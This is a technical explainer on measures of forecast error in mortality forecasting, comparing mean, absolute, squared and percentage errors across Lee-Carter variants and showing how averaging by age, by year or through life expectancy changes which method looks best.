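# Measures of forecast error: mean error, MSE, MPE and MAPE, and how averaging across ages or years changes the verdict

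## Forecast errors by age and year, and six ways to summarise them

Measures of forecast error summarise the differences between a set of forecasts and the actual values in one or a few numbers. Forecasters use them to see whether a method tends to forecast too high or too low and how far off it usually is, and to choose between methods. The usual measures average the errors themselves, their absolute values, their squares, or the errors as percentages.

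When forecasting a single series, such as a shop's monthly sales, there is one error per month and little doubt about what to average. Demographers forecast a death rate for every age in every future year, so their errors fill a grid, and they have to choose a direction in which to average them as well as a formula. These choices can change which method appears most accurate. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006), in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, compared five methods on data from ten developed countries. Four of the methods beat the oldest one by up to 61% on errors in the logarithms of death rates, but there were no significant differences among the five on errors in life expectancy.

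### Testing a forecast on held-back years

Nobody can check a forecast of mortality in 2050 yet, so researchers test their methods on past data. They fit the model to the earlier years, forecast the later years and compare the forecasts with the recorded values. The forecasts must not use any data from the later years, called the hold-out period. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* describes forecasting this period "using only information from the fitting period". The textbook chapter *Evaluating forecast accuracy* explains that a model's residuals, the gaps between the model and the data it was fitted to, do not reliably indicate how large its errors will be on new data.

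Booth and colleagues fitted their five methods to data up to 1985 and forecast the years 1986 to 2000. The last year of data that a forecast uses, here 1985, is its starting year, which demographers call the jump-off year. The horizon is the number of years between the starting year and the year forecast, so 1986 has a horizon of 1 and 2000 a horizon of 15. The researchers used single years of age but grouped everyone aged 95 or over, because rates at those ages are erratic. That makes 96 age groups and 15 years, or 1,440 errors for each method in each population. With five methods, and men and women in ten countries, they had 144,000 errors in total.

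The error table is the grid of these errors for one method and one population, with a row for each age and a column for each year. The entry for age x and year t is

e(x,t) = actual value − forecast

so a positive error means that the forecast was too low. Plenty of authors subtract the other way round. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, prefers forecast minus actual, on the ground that a positive error then goes with a forecast that was too high, which is what most people expect. Booth and colleagues do the same. Either convention works, but a reader who confuses them will get every statement about bias backwards. Only the measures that drop the sign escape the problem.

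The values in the table may be death rates or something computed from them. A death rate is the number of deaths at a given age in a year, divided by the person-years that people lived at that age in that year. (Someone alive all year adds one person-year, and someone who dies at the end of June adds about half.) Fifty deaths in 10,000 person-years make a death rate of 0.005. Most mortality models use the natural logarithm of the death rate, which here is −5.30. Death rates at the oldest ages are thousands of times those of ten-year-olds, and taking logarithms compresses this range. The error in a log death rate also depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the actual rate, so a forecast of 0.006 against an actual rate of 0.005 has the same log error, −0.18, as a forecast of 0.6 against an actual rate of 0.5.

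Life expectancy at birth summarises a year's death rates in one figure, the average length of life if those rates applied for a whole lifetime. To calculate it, demographers first convert the death rate m at each age into q, the probability of dying before the next birthday. *Forecasting Mortality, Fertility, Migration and Population Data* (Hyndman, 2025), the manual for an R package, gives the formula q = m / (1 + (1 − a)m), where a is the average fraction of the year lived by people who die at that age. Demographers then apply these probabilities to an imaginary group of newborns, add up the years the group lives and divide by the number of births. A death in infancy removes far more years from that total than a death at 90, so errors at different ages affect life expectancy very unequally.

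### The Lee-Carter model

Much of the evidence about errors in mortality forecasts concerns one model and its descendants. Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published it in 1992, and it remains the usual point of comparison. The formula is

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)·k(t) + ε(x,t)

where m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t. The term a(x) is the average log death rate at that age over the years of data. The index k(t) has one value per year and tracks the general level of mortality, while b(x) measures how strongly the log death rate at age x moves when the index moves. Whatever the model cannot account for goes into ε(x,t). Two conventions pin the numbers down: the b(x) sum to 1 over all ages, and the k(t) sum to 0 over all years. A matrix method, singular value decomposition, finds the b and k that fit the table of log death rates best. Lee and Carter then adjust each year's k so that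 the model reproduces the total number of deaths in that year.

To forecast, only k needs extending. Lee and Carter used a random walk with drift, k(t) = k(t−1) + d + e(t), in which d is the average yearly change and e(t) is a random shock (unrelated to the forecast errors above). From a starting year T, the forecast h years ahead is

ln m(x,T+h) = a(x) + b(x)·[k(T) + h·d]

The forecast log death rate at each age therefore follows a straight line with its own slope. If d is −2, the log death rate at an age where b is 0.01 falls by 0.02 a year, and the death rate is 18% lower after ten years. At an age where b is 0.02, the death rate is 33% lower after ten years. *Thirty years on*, a review of the method by Basellini, Camarda and Booth (2023), calls the index "almost invariably linear". This linearity is the main reason such a simple forecast does as well as it does.

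It also means the errors are unlikely to be scattered at random over the table. If mortality at some age starts to improve faster than it used to, the forecast for that age will be too high by a growing margin each year. The line can also start from the wrong place, because the model's fitted rates for the starting year may not match the actual ones. Booth and colleagues cite a test by Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller on US data for 1900 to 1989, in which this mismatch alone amounted to 0.6 years of life expectancy. To remove it, Lee and Miller started from the actual rates.

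### The six measures

Take n errors e₁ to eₙ, and call the matching actual values y₁ to yₙ. The six common summaries are:

- Mean error: ME = (1/n) Σ eᵢ
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |eᵢ|
- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ eᵢ²
- Root mean squared error: RMSE = √MSE
- Mean percentage error: MPE = (100/n) Σ (eᵢ / yᵢ)
- Mean absolute percentage error: MAPE = (100/n) Σ |eᵢ / yᵢ|

The vertical bars mean that each error is converted to its absolute value before the errors are added. Errors of 2 and −2 therefore have an MAE of 2, whereas adding them first and then taking the absolute value gives zero.

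The ME and MPE keep the signs of the errors and measure bias, the tendency to forecast too high or too low on average. The other four measure accuracy, which is how close the forecasts come regardless of direction. For a forecast in dollars, the ME, MAE and RMSE are in dollars. The MSE is in squared dollars, which is the main reason for taking its root. The MPE and MAPE have no unit, so people often use them to compare series of very different size.

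Two forecasts are enough to show all six at work. The actual values are 10 and 100, and the forecasts were 15 and 90.

| | Actual | Forecast | Error | Size of error | Squared error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First value | 10 | 15 | −5 | 5 | 25 | −50% |
| Second value | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Average | | | 2.5 (ME) | 7.5 (MAE) | 62.5 (MSE) | −20% (MPE) |

The RMSE is the square root of 62.5, about 7.9. The MAPE is the average of 50% and 10%, which is 30%.

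The ME is positive, indicating that the forecasts were too low on average, but the MPE is negative, indicating that they were too high. These two measures of bias disagree because the MPE divides each error by its own actual value, and this changes which of the two errors has more weight.

The same thing happens with real death rates. On a help page for the R package, Hyndman fits the Lee-Carter model to French data for 1816 to 2006, at ages 0 to 100, and prints the averages. By the mean error, the fitted death rates are too low by 0.00051, or about one death in 2,000 person-years. By the mean percentage error, they are 3.2% too high. (These are residuals from years that the model had already seen, so they show how the measures behave and say little about how well the model forecasts.)

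### Collapsing the table by age or by year

All six formulas work on any list of errors, whether they come from one row of an error table, one column, or the whole table. The small table below contains invented errors in log death rates.

| Age | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | Mean error for the age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| 80 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
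| Mean error for the year | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

Averaging across years gives one value per age, shown in the right-hand column. The forecasts were much too high for infants and too low for 40-year-olds. Averaging across ages gives one value per year, shown in the bottom row. By this measure the forecasts look close to perfect and seem to improve with time, although the error at every age is growing. The column and the row both average −0.01 because the table is complete and every entry counts equally. The ranking of models can depend on which of the two sets of averages a researcher uses.

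Hyndman's demography package computes both margins with the function compare.demogdata, which takes a set of actual rates and a set of forecasts and keeps the years they have in common. According to the help page, it returns the ME, MSE, MPE and MAPE "averaged across years", with one value per age, and four matching measures "integrated across ages", with one value per year: the integrated error (IE), the integrated squared error (ISE) and the two integrated percentage errors (IPE and IAPE). It also returns the actual and forecast life expectancy for each year. In the help page's example, Hyndman fits a model to French death rates for 1921 to 1980, forecasts 20 years ahead, and plots the ME against age and the ISE against calendar year. All the forecasts start from the same year, so the value for 2000 is also the value for a horizon of 20 years.

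The source code, Hyndman's *Functional demographic model*, is a better guide to these numbers than the help page, which is incomplete and in one place wrong. The code computes every error as forecast minus actual, so a positive ME means that the forecast was too high. The help page wrongly defines the life expectancy error as actual minus forecast. It also leaves out the mean absolute error and its integrated counterpart, which the output includes.

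The measures also use different scales. For mortality data, the code calculates the ME, MAE and MSE from log death rates and the MPE and MAPE from the death rates themselves, then prints them side by side. An ME of 0.05 and an MPE of 0.05 both mean that the forecast rates were about 5% too high on average, but the ME averages differences between logarithms and the MPE averages errors as fractions of the actual rates. If nobody died at some age in some year, neither scale works for that age, because zero has no finite logarithm and no percentage error. An optional setting replaces the zeros with estimates, but only for the measures on the log scale, so the MAPE for that age stays infinite.

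As for the integral, the code treats the errors of one year as a continuous curve over age. It draws a natural spline, a smooth curve that passes through the error at every age, and reads off its height at 1,000 evenly spaced points. It averages these heights and multiplies the average by the age range:

IE(t) ≈ (highest age − lowest age) × average height of the error curve in year t

The squared and absolute versions square the heights, or drop their signs, before averaging. An integrated error is therefore close to the plain average across ages times the number of years that the ages span. In the French Lee-Carter example, the MAPE is 0.143 and the IAPE is 14.26. The IAPE can be read as the MAPE in per cent here only because the ages run from 0 to 100. Errors of the same average size over ages 50 to 100 would give an IAPE of about 7. The integral is not weighted by deaths or population,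 so a year of age at which ten people died counts as much as one at which ten thousand died, except that the two end ages count for less because the curve stops there.

With a complete table, the integrated measures carry much the same information as a simple average down each column. But if the error at even one age is missing, the code leaves that year out of the integrated measures altogether, whereas the averages by age still use the year's other entries. One of Hyndman's French examples fits a more flexible model to ages 0 to 110, and some rates at the highest ages are likely to be missing or unusable. By the averages across years, the model's fitted log death rates are too low by 0.099, with a mean squared error of 0.057. By the integrated measures, divided by the age range of 110, the same fitted values are too high by 0.004, with a mean squared error of 0.007. The dropped years are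 the most likely cause of the difference.

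## Mean error: how errors of opposite sign cancel

In the table of invented errors above, the mean error for 1988 was zero only because an error of −0.20 for infants offset errors of 0.14 and 0.06 at ages 40 and 80. A perfect forecast would also have an ME of zero, so the ME alone can't distinguish the two. The MAE is 0.13 for 1988 and would be zero for a perfect forecast.

Read together, the two measures also reveal how much has cancelled. Let U be the sum of the errors where the forecast was too low, and O the total size of the errors where it was too high. Then

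ME = (U − O)/n and MAE = (U + O)/n

which rearranges to

U/n = (MAE + ME)/2 and O/n = (MAE − ME)/2

The ME cannot exceed the MAE in size, and the two are equal in size only if every forecast missed in the same direction. An ME of zero means that U and O are equal, however large they are.

Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, tested ten methods on data from 14 countries by repeatedly forecasting one year ahead. For one method, positive and negative errors cancelled, and the ME of its forecasts of male log death rates was 0.000. The MAE was 0.132, so a typical forecast missed the death rate by roughly 13%.

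A method can do well on bias and badly on accuracy, or the other way round. (The MSE combines the two, since it equals the square of the ME plus the variance of the errors.) *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space* (Clark, 2026) compares a new method with Lee-Carter on 9,507 forecasts of life expectancy, up to 50 years ahead. Lee-Carter had a slightly smaller MAE, 3.8 years against 4.1, but its forecasts were 3.2 years too low on average, while the new method's were 1.1 years too high.

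By the formulas above, forecasts that were too low account for 3.5 of Lee-Carter's 3.8 years, and forecasts that were too high account for the other 0.3. For the new method, the split is 1.5 years too low and 2.6 too high. Clark calls the small bias the method's most distinctive result. The bias is small because the errors in the two directions are more evenly balanced; the errors themselves are no smaller. That balance is useful to someone adding up forecasts for many countries, but much less useful to someone who needs a forecast for one.

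Biases of opposite sign can also be useful, because averaging two methods' forecasts partly cancels them. *Multi-dimensional Mortality (MDMx)* (2026) tests a related method against an older one by Rob Hyndman and Shahid Ullah. The two almost tied on life expectancy, with MAEs of 1.436 and 1.439 years, but the new method's forecasts were 0.35 years too high on average and the older method's were 0.66 years too low. The average of the two forecasts would be about 0.16 years too low.

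### Five methods in ten countries

The comparison by Booth and colleagues shows how much the choice between ME and MAE can matter. They took data from the Human Mortality Database for Australia, Canada, Denmark, England and Wales, Finland, France, Italy, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Their five methods all descend from the Lee-Carter model:

- **Lee-Carter**, the original, uses data from 1900 (1921 for Australia and Canada). It adjusts the index k to match total deaths and starts the forecast from the model's fitted rates.
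- **Lee-Miller** uses data from 1950, adjusts k to match life expectancy and starts from the actual rates.
- **Booth-Maindonald-Smith** uses only the recent period in which k is close to a straight line, starting between 1962 and 1976 in these countries. It adjusts k to match the age distribution of deaths and starts from the fitted rates.
- **Hyndman-Ullah** uses data from 1950, smooths the death rates over age and has six pairs of b and k instead of one. It makes no adjustment.
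- **De Jong-Tickle** uses data from 1950 and keeps a single index, but makes b vary smoothly with age. It starts from a smoothed average of the last two years.

The table gives the results for log death rates in the test years, 1986 to 2000, averaged over ages, years and countries. A positive ME means the forecasts were too low.

| | Lee-Carter | Lee-Miller | Booth-Maindonald-Smith | Hyndman-Ullah | De Jong-Tickle |
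|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ME | 0.11 | −0.06 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Men, MAE | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Women, ME | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Women, MAE | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Booth and colleagues tested each method for bias, separately for men and women, using a t-test of whether the average of the ten countries' mean errors differed from zero. The original Lee-Carter forecasts were significantly too low for men (p = 0.03) and for women (p below 0.005). The Lee-Miller and De Jong-Tickle forecasts were significantly too high for men (both p below 0.005). Only Booth-Maindonald-Smith and Hyndman-Ullah showed no significant bias for either sex.

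The evidence of bias in the forecasts for men is stronger for Lee-Miller than for Lee-Carter, even though Lee-Carter's average error is almost twice as large, because the test depends on how well the countries agree. Lee-Miller's forecasts for men had zero average error or were too high on average in all ten countries. Lee-Carter's average forecasts ranged from 0.28 too low in England and Wales to 0.17 too high in Norway, so its errors partly cancelled between countries as well.

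To compare accuracy, the researchers ran an analysis of variance on the MAEs, with method and country as factors. The methods differed significantly (p < 0.001). Tukey's test, which compares every pair of methods and adjusts for the number of comparisons, found a significant difference between the original Lee-Carter method and each of the other four (p < 0.001), but no significant difference among those four (every p above 0.86).

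Choosing a method by ME alone could lead to the wrong choice for a particular country. For Danish men, the original Lee-Carter method had the smallest bias of the five. Its forecasts were 0.04 too high on average, while the others were between 0.10 and 0.13 too high. But its MAE of 0.19 was no better than Hyndman-Ullah's and worse than two other methods'.

### Why the male forecasts look less biased

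The original Lee-Carter method's ME was more than three times as large for women as for men (0.38 against 0.11), but its MAE was only about 1.5 times as large (0.45 against 0.31). Forecasts that were too low contributed 0.21 to the MAE for men and forecasts that were too high contributed 0.10, so a good part of the error cancelled in the ME. For women, the contributions were about 0.41 and 0.04, so little cancelled.

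Much of the cancelling was between young and old ages. Averaged over countries, the Lee-Carter forecasts were far too low at young ages, especially for women, and slightly too high at old ages. Booth and colleagues trace this to the long fitting period. Bohk-Ewald, Ebeling and Rau (2017) point out in *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* that mortality fell steeply among infants and young children in the first half of the twentieth century, while more recent gains came mostly among adults and the elderly. A b(x) estimated from 1900 onwards carries the old pattern into the forecast, so death rates fall too fast at young ages and too slowly at old ages.

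The other four methods had a milder version of the same problem. All five methods gave rates that were too low for men aged 30 to 40 and too high for men over 45. For women, all five gave rates that were too low between ages 20 and 45. An overall ME near zero hides this pattern, but a plot of the ME against age shows it. *Forecasting mortality rates with functional signatures* (2024) plots the ME by age for a new version of the Hyndman-Ullah method. On French data, the ME is close to zero at most ages, even ten years ahead. On Australian data, the forecasts are too low between ages 20 and 40, and the gap is wider ten years ahead than five. A plot by age still averages over years, so errors from different years can cancel in it.

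In the study by Shang and colleagues, Lee-Miller was the least biased of ten methods overall because its errors cancelled over years, but it was not the most accurate. Its forecasts were on average 0.007 too high for men and 0.002 too low for women, with MAEs of 0.128 and 0.156. The most accurate method was a version of Hyndman-Ullah that gives recent years more weight. Its forecasts were on average 0.043 too high for men and 0.035 too high for women, but its MAEs were 0.106 and 0.124.

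Lee-Miller starts every forecast from the latest actual rates. If an epidemic raises death rates for one year, the forecast for that year is too low, and the next one, which starts from the raised rates, is too high. Over 30 such forecasts, most of these errors cancel in the ME, but they all count in the MAE. Shang and colleagues call Lee-Miller's small bias mainly an artefact of this averaging and warn that it may not hold at longer horizons.

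### Life expectancy as a weighted sum

Life expectancy combines the death rates at all ages into one number, so errors at different ages can cancel before anyone computes an ME or an MAE. For small changes in death rates, the effect is

Δe₀ ≈ −Σ l(x) · e(x) · Δm(x)

where e₀ is life expectancy at birth, l(x) is the proportion of newborns who survive to age x, e(x) is the remaining life expectancy at that age, and Δm(x) is the change in the death rate.

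If the death rate at age 60 rises by 0.001, one more person in every thousand who reach 60 dies at that age and loses the years they would otherwise have lived. If 90% of newborns reach 60 and can then expect another 22 years, life expectancy at birth falls by 0.9 × 22 × 0.001, or about 0.02 years, which is roughly a week.

*How life expectancy varies with perturbations in age-specific mortality* (Wrycza and Baudisch, 2012) proves the formula and traces it to work by Edwin Wilson in 1938. A rise in the death rate at age x lowers the chance of being alive at every later age by roughly the same fraction. Life expectancy is the sum of the chances of being alive at each age, and the part of that sum beyond age x is l(x)·e(x). The formula is approximate because it takes both l(x) and e(x) from the same set of death rates. The course notes *Life Expectancy Decompositions* (2017) show that it becomes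 exact in continuous time if l(x) comes from one set of rates and e(x) from the other.

Errors in log death rates have different weights. A small change Δm(x) in the death rate equals m(x) times the change in the log rate, so the weight at age x becomes l(x)·m(x)·e(x). This is the share of all deaths that occur at that age times the years of life lost with each of those deaths. Vaupel and Canudas Romo (2003) use this form in *Decomposing Change in Life Expectancy*. The sum of the weights over all ages is the average number of years of life lost per death, which they calculate for Sweden as 22.4 in 1903, 12.0 in 1953 and 10.1 in 1998. If every log death rate in a forecast for Sweden in 1998 had been 0.10 too low, the forecast life expectancy would have been about one year too high.

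The ME of the log rates gives all ages the same weight, whereas life expectancy gives most weight to the ages at which most people die. With round numbers for a low-mortality population:

| | Age 30 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate, m | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Proportion surviving, l | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Remaining life expectancy, e | 45 years | 9 years |
| Weight, l × m × e | 0.044 | 0.27 |
| Log error | 0.30 (forecast too low) | −0.10 (forecast too high) |
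| Effect on forecast life expectancy | 5 days too high | 10 days too low |

The two log errors average 0.10, so by the ME the forecast death rates are too low. The forecast life expectancy is nevertheless five days too low, rather than too high, because an error at age 75 affects it six times as much as an equal error at age 30.

This explains the odd combination of results that Booth and colleagues found for men. Their errors in life expectancy are shown below in years. Positive values again mean that the forecasts were too low.

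| | Lee-Carter | Lee-Miller | Booth-Maindonald-Smith | Hyndman-Ullah | De Jong-Tickle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ME | 0.77 | 1.03 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Men, MAE | 0.89 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Women, ME | −0.28 | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| Women, MAE | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.44 |

The original Lee-Carter method forecast log death rates for men that were 0.11 too low on average. If that error were the same at every age, and the weights added up to about 10 as in Sweden, forecast life expectancy would be about 1.1 years too high. It was in fact 0.77 years too low. The large errors at young ages dominated the average log error but hardly affected life expectancy, while the smaller errors at old ages affected it a great deal.

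The effect is even larger for women. An error of 0.38 at every age would put life expectancy nearly four years too high, but the forecasts were only 0.28 years too high, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.25). None of the five methods was significantly biased for women, while all five gave forecasts that were significantly too low for men. The earlier result that the methods did not differ significantly on life expectancy comes from an analysis of variance on these MAEs (p = 0.21).

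Switching from the ME to the MAE of life expectancy does not stop errors at different ages from cancelling. As Shang and colleagues note, these errors cancel when the forecaster calculates each year's life expectancy, before taking any absolute value. The MAE only prevents cancellation between years and countries.

### An adjustment that helps one measure and hurts the other

Booth and colleagues also separated the three Lee-Carter variants into their components. They combined three fitting periods, four ways of treating the index k and two kinds of starting rates, making 24 versions. The table compares the versions with no adjustment to those that adjust k to total deaths, as Lee and Carter did. The values are MAEs averaged over both sexes and all ten countries. The short fitting period is the one the Booth-Maindonald-Smith method selects.

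| Fitting period | Starting rates | Log rates, no adjustment | Log rates, adjusted | Life expectancy, no adjustment | Life expectancy, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Fitted | 0.236 | 0.384 | 1.809 | 0.775 |
| Long | Actual | 0.177 | 0.184 | 0.826 | 0.718 |
| From 1950 | Fitted | 0.175 | 0.187 | 0.956 | 0.850 |
| From 1950 | Actual | 0.171 | 0.171 | 0.749 | 0.756 |
| Short | Fitted | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.492 | 0.535 |
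| Short | Actual | 0.166 | 0.172 | 0.484 | 0.498 |

In the first row, the adjustment increases the error in log rates by 63% but cuts the error in life expectancy by 57%. Reporting only one of these measures would lead to the opposite conclusion from reporting only the other.

Without the adjustment to k, the model gives the log errors at all ages equal weight, and with a long fitting period its death rates at old ages are too high. Because most deaths occur at those ages, reproducing the total number of deaths requires lowering k until the old-age rates are about right.

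But k moves the rates at every age. Suppose b is 0.005 at age 75 and 0.015 at age 10. To lower the log death rate at age 75 by 0.10, k must fall by 20, which also lowers the log rate at age 10 by 0.30. The adjustment removes an error at age 75 that matters to life expectancy, but the larger error it creates at age 10 has little effect. The MAE of the log rates counts both ages equally, so it rises.

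Shang and colleagues found the same reversal with more countries and with forecasts one year ahead. For women, the adjusted Lee-Carter method had an MAE of 0.426 in log rates, compared with 0.192 without the adjustment. The adjusted method was more accurate for life expectancy, with an error of 0.82 years compared with 1.48.

The adjustment makes much less difference in the remaining rows of the table. A forecast that starts from the actual rates has no initial gap, and a short fitting period gives a b(x) closer to the current pattern. The two measures therefore disagree most where the model fits worst.

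Booth and colleagues conclude that the finer differences in accuracy for life expectancy are "largely a matter of luck". They argue that converting log rates to rates and then to life expectancy involves such complex weights and cancellations that one can infer little about the underlying rates from the result. "Luck" is perhaps too strong, since Shang and colleagues found a clear link between the age pattern of a method's errors and the size and sign of its errors in life expectancy, as the formula implies. But there is no reason to expect errors that offset each other over one 15-year test to keep doing so. And if the age pattern is wrong, a long-range forecast will have the wrong numbers of people at each age, even if its life expectancy is right.

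Clark gives a recent example. The United Nations forecasts life expectancy first and then derives death rates by age from it. At short horizons, Clark's reconstruction of this procedure forecast life expectancy better than the new flow-field method, but its death rates by age were worse at every horizon. Over all horizons, the MAE of the log rates, weighted by the proportion surviving to each age, was 1.14 for the reconstruction and 0.42 for the new method.

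### Lifespan disparity as a second test

Bohk-Ewald and colleagues propose testing forecasts on life expectancy and also on lifespan disparity, which is how much people's ages at death vary. They measure it as the average number of years lost to death, written e†, which equals the sum of the weights for log errors given above. It is large when many people die young, and it would be zero if everyone died at the same age.

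Disparity can reveal errors that don't show up in life expectancy, because the two respond differently to deaths at old ages. Preventing a death at any age raises life expectancy. *The ratio of expansion to compression* explains that, for disparity, most populations have a threshold age. Preventing deaths below that age brings ages at death closer together and lowers disparity, while preventing deaths above it spreads them out.

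If a forecast's death rates are too low at young ages and too high at very old ages, the first error raises forecast life expectancy and the second lowers it. But the errors add up in disparity, because too few early deaths and too few people surviving to extreme ages both make the forecast disparity too low.

Bohk-Ewald and colleagues tried this on women in three countries. They used the original Lee-Carter model, a rotating version that gradually shifts the fastest improvements from younger to older ages, and a model by Bohk-Ewald and Rau that forecasts rates of improvement instead of death rates. They fitted the models to data from 1965–1990 and forecast 1991–2009. The table shows the mean absolute percentage errors.

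| | Lee-Carter: life expectancy | Lee-Carter: disparity | Rotating: life expectancy | Rotating: disparity | Bohk-Ewald and Rau: life expectancy | Bohk-Ewald and Rau: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Japan | 0.2% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Denmark | 0.8% | 6.5% | 0.7% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

For Japan, all three models look excellent on life expectancy, but they forecast too steep a decline in disparity among women, because that decline had slowed. For Denmark, the two Lee-Carter models forecast a rise in disparity when it was falling sharply. The researchers constrained the rotating version's life expectancy to within 0.1 years of the original model's, so a test on life expectancy could barely distinguish the two, whatever their death rates by age.

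The percentages exaggerate how much harder disparity is to forecast. Life expectancy in these populations is around 80 years and disparity around 10, so an error of a given number of years is about eight times as large in percentage terms for disparity as for life expectancy. Across all models, countries and four different fitting periods, the average errors were 1% for life expectancy and 4.6% for disparity, or about 0.8 and 0.5 years. The Japanese result still holds in years, with Lee-Carter errors of less than 0.2 for life expectancy and nearly 0.9 for disparity. Bohk-Ewald and colleagues present their three countries as illustrations and say that ranking the models would take far more data.

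Errors can cancel in disparity too. If the forecast death rates are too low on both sides of the threshold age, their effects on disparity offset each other, but life expectancy comes out too high. This is a reason to use the two measures together. Errors of opposite sign at neighbouring ages can still cancel in both measures, and can be seen only by examining the errors age by age.

Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald (2023), in *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting*, have since applied the double test on a larger scale. They used the Lee-Carter model to forecast women's mortality 20 years ahead in 24 countries, from starting years as early as 1780. For starting years around the middle of that range, when disparity was falling quickly, some forecasts of it were as much as 80% too high. For starting years from 1980 to 1997, the forecasts of both measures were mostly accurate, though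 those of disparity still tended to be slightly too high.

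## Absolute and squared errors: MAE, MSE and RMSE

The MAE and the MSE both stop errors of opposite sign from cancelling, but they differ in how much a large error counts. Suppose two models each make four forecasts. Model A is too low by 3 every time. Model B is exactly right three times and too low by 8 once.

| | Errors | MAE | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
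| Model B | 0, 0, 0, 8 | 2 | 16 | 4 |

B is more accurate by the MAE and A is more accurate by the MSE. An error of 8 counts as much as eight errors of 1 in the MAE, but as much as 64 of them in the MSE. The two measures disagree whenever B's one error is between 6 and 12. If it were smaller than 6, B would be more accurate by both measures, and if it were larger than 12, A would be.

Taking the square root doesn't change the ranking, so A also has the lower RMSE. The RMSE is never smaller than the MAE, and the two are equal only if all the errors are the same size, as A's are. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors. An RMSE far above the MAE is therefore a sign that a few errors are much larger than the rest.

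When averaged over several series, RMSE and MSE can rank models differently. If one model has RMSEs of 3 and 3 on two series and another has 0 and 5, the second has the lower average RMSE (2.5 against 3) but the higher average MSE (12.5 against 9).

In mortality data, large errors often come from epidemics and wars. Suppose a forecast of log death rates misses by 0.1 in each of nine ordinary years and by 0.5 in one epidemic year, when death rates are 65% higher than forecast. The epidemic year accounts for 36% of the MAE and 74% of the MSE. Reducing the error in the epidemic year from 0.50 to 0.45 would lower the MSE about as much as reducing it from 0.10 to 0.07 in each of the other nine years, although luck could easily produce the first improvement and would be unlikely to produce the second.

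Academic researchers mostly use squared errors, while businesses more often use absolute errors. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, reviewed the 2008 volumes of leading journals. Of 63 forecasting papers in *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 used squared errors and 8 used absolute errors. For businesses, Gneiting cites survey figures from 2007, in which 9% of respondents used squared errors and 36% used absolute errors.

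### Units

Because the MSE is in squared units, switching a life expectancy forecast from years to months multiplies the MAE and RMSE by 12 but the MSE by 144. The ranking of the models stays the same, but the size of an MSE is hard to judge. For death rates, a seemingly negligible MSE of 0.000001 corresponds to an RMSE of 0.001, which is about the whole death rate of a 30-year-old in a low-mortality country.

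Improvements also look bigger in squared units. Halving the MSE reduces the RMSE by only 29%.

Neither measure allows a fair comparison between series of very different size. The largest series dominate an average over such series, especially when errors are squared. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026), a benchmark for general-purpose forecasting models, therefore rescales every series with its own mean and standard deviation before computing the MSE and RMSE.

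### Squared bias plus variance

The MSE, as noted above, combines bias and scatter. To derive the split, call the mean error ē and write each error as ē + (eᵢ − ē). Squaring this and averaging over all n errors gives

MSE = ē² + (2ē/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē) + (1/n) Σ (eᵢ − ē)²

The middle term is zero, because deviations from an average always add up to zero. That leaves

MSE = (mean error)² + variance of the errors

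For model A this is 9 + 0, and for model B it is 4 + 12. A's error is all bias, so adding 3 to every forecast would make A perfect. The same correction would help with future forecasts only if the bias persists. If A's errors had alternated between 3 and −3, the MSE would still be 9, but the split would be 0 + 9 and no constant correction would help.

In the French example above, a flexible model's fitted log death rates were too low by 0.099 on average, with an MSE of 0.057. Squared bias makes up 0.010 of the MSE and variance the other 0.047, so correcting the average level would remove only 17% of the MSE.

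B's forecasts are too low by 2 on average. Adding 2 to all of them changes the errors to −2, −2, −2 and 6. The MSE falls from 16 to 12, the lowest possible with a constant correction, but the MAE rises from 2 to 3 because three perfect forecasts are now wrong.

### The mean and the median as targets

The same conflict arises before the outcome is known. A forecaster usually has a range of possible outcomes in mind, some more likely than others, but has to give a single number, and the best number depends on the error measure.

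Let Y be the unknown outcome and f the forecast. The algebra of the last section gives

expected value of (Y − f)² = (mean of Y − f)² + variance of Y

The forecaster cannot change the variance of Y, so the expected squared error is smallest when f is the mean of Y.

For the absolute error, imagine raising f by a tiny amount δ. If Y turns out to be above f, the error shrinks by δ, and if Y turns out to be below f, the error grows by δ. The expected absolute error therefore changes by

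δ × [P(Y < f) − P(Y > f)]

Raising the forecast lowers the expected absolute error as long as Y is more likely to be above the forecast than below it. The best forecast by this measure is therefore the median of Y, since Y is equally likely to fall on either side of it.

With a symmetric distribution, the mean and median coincide and the forecaster has no dilemma. With a skewed one they differ. Suppose the logarithm of Y has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Then Y has a lognormal distribution, with a median of 1 and a mean of exp(0.5²/2) = 1.133. The expected results for the two forecasts are:

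| Forecast | Mean error | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the median) | 0.133 | 0.434 | 0.382 |
| 1.133 (the mean) | 0 | 0.447 | 0.365 |

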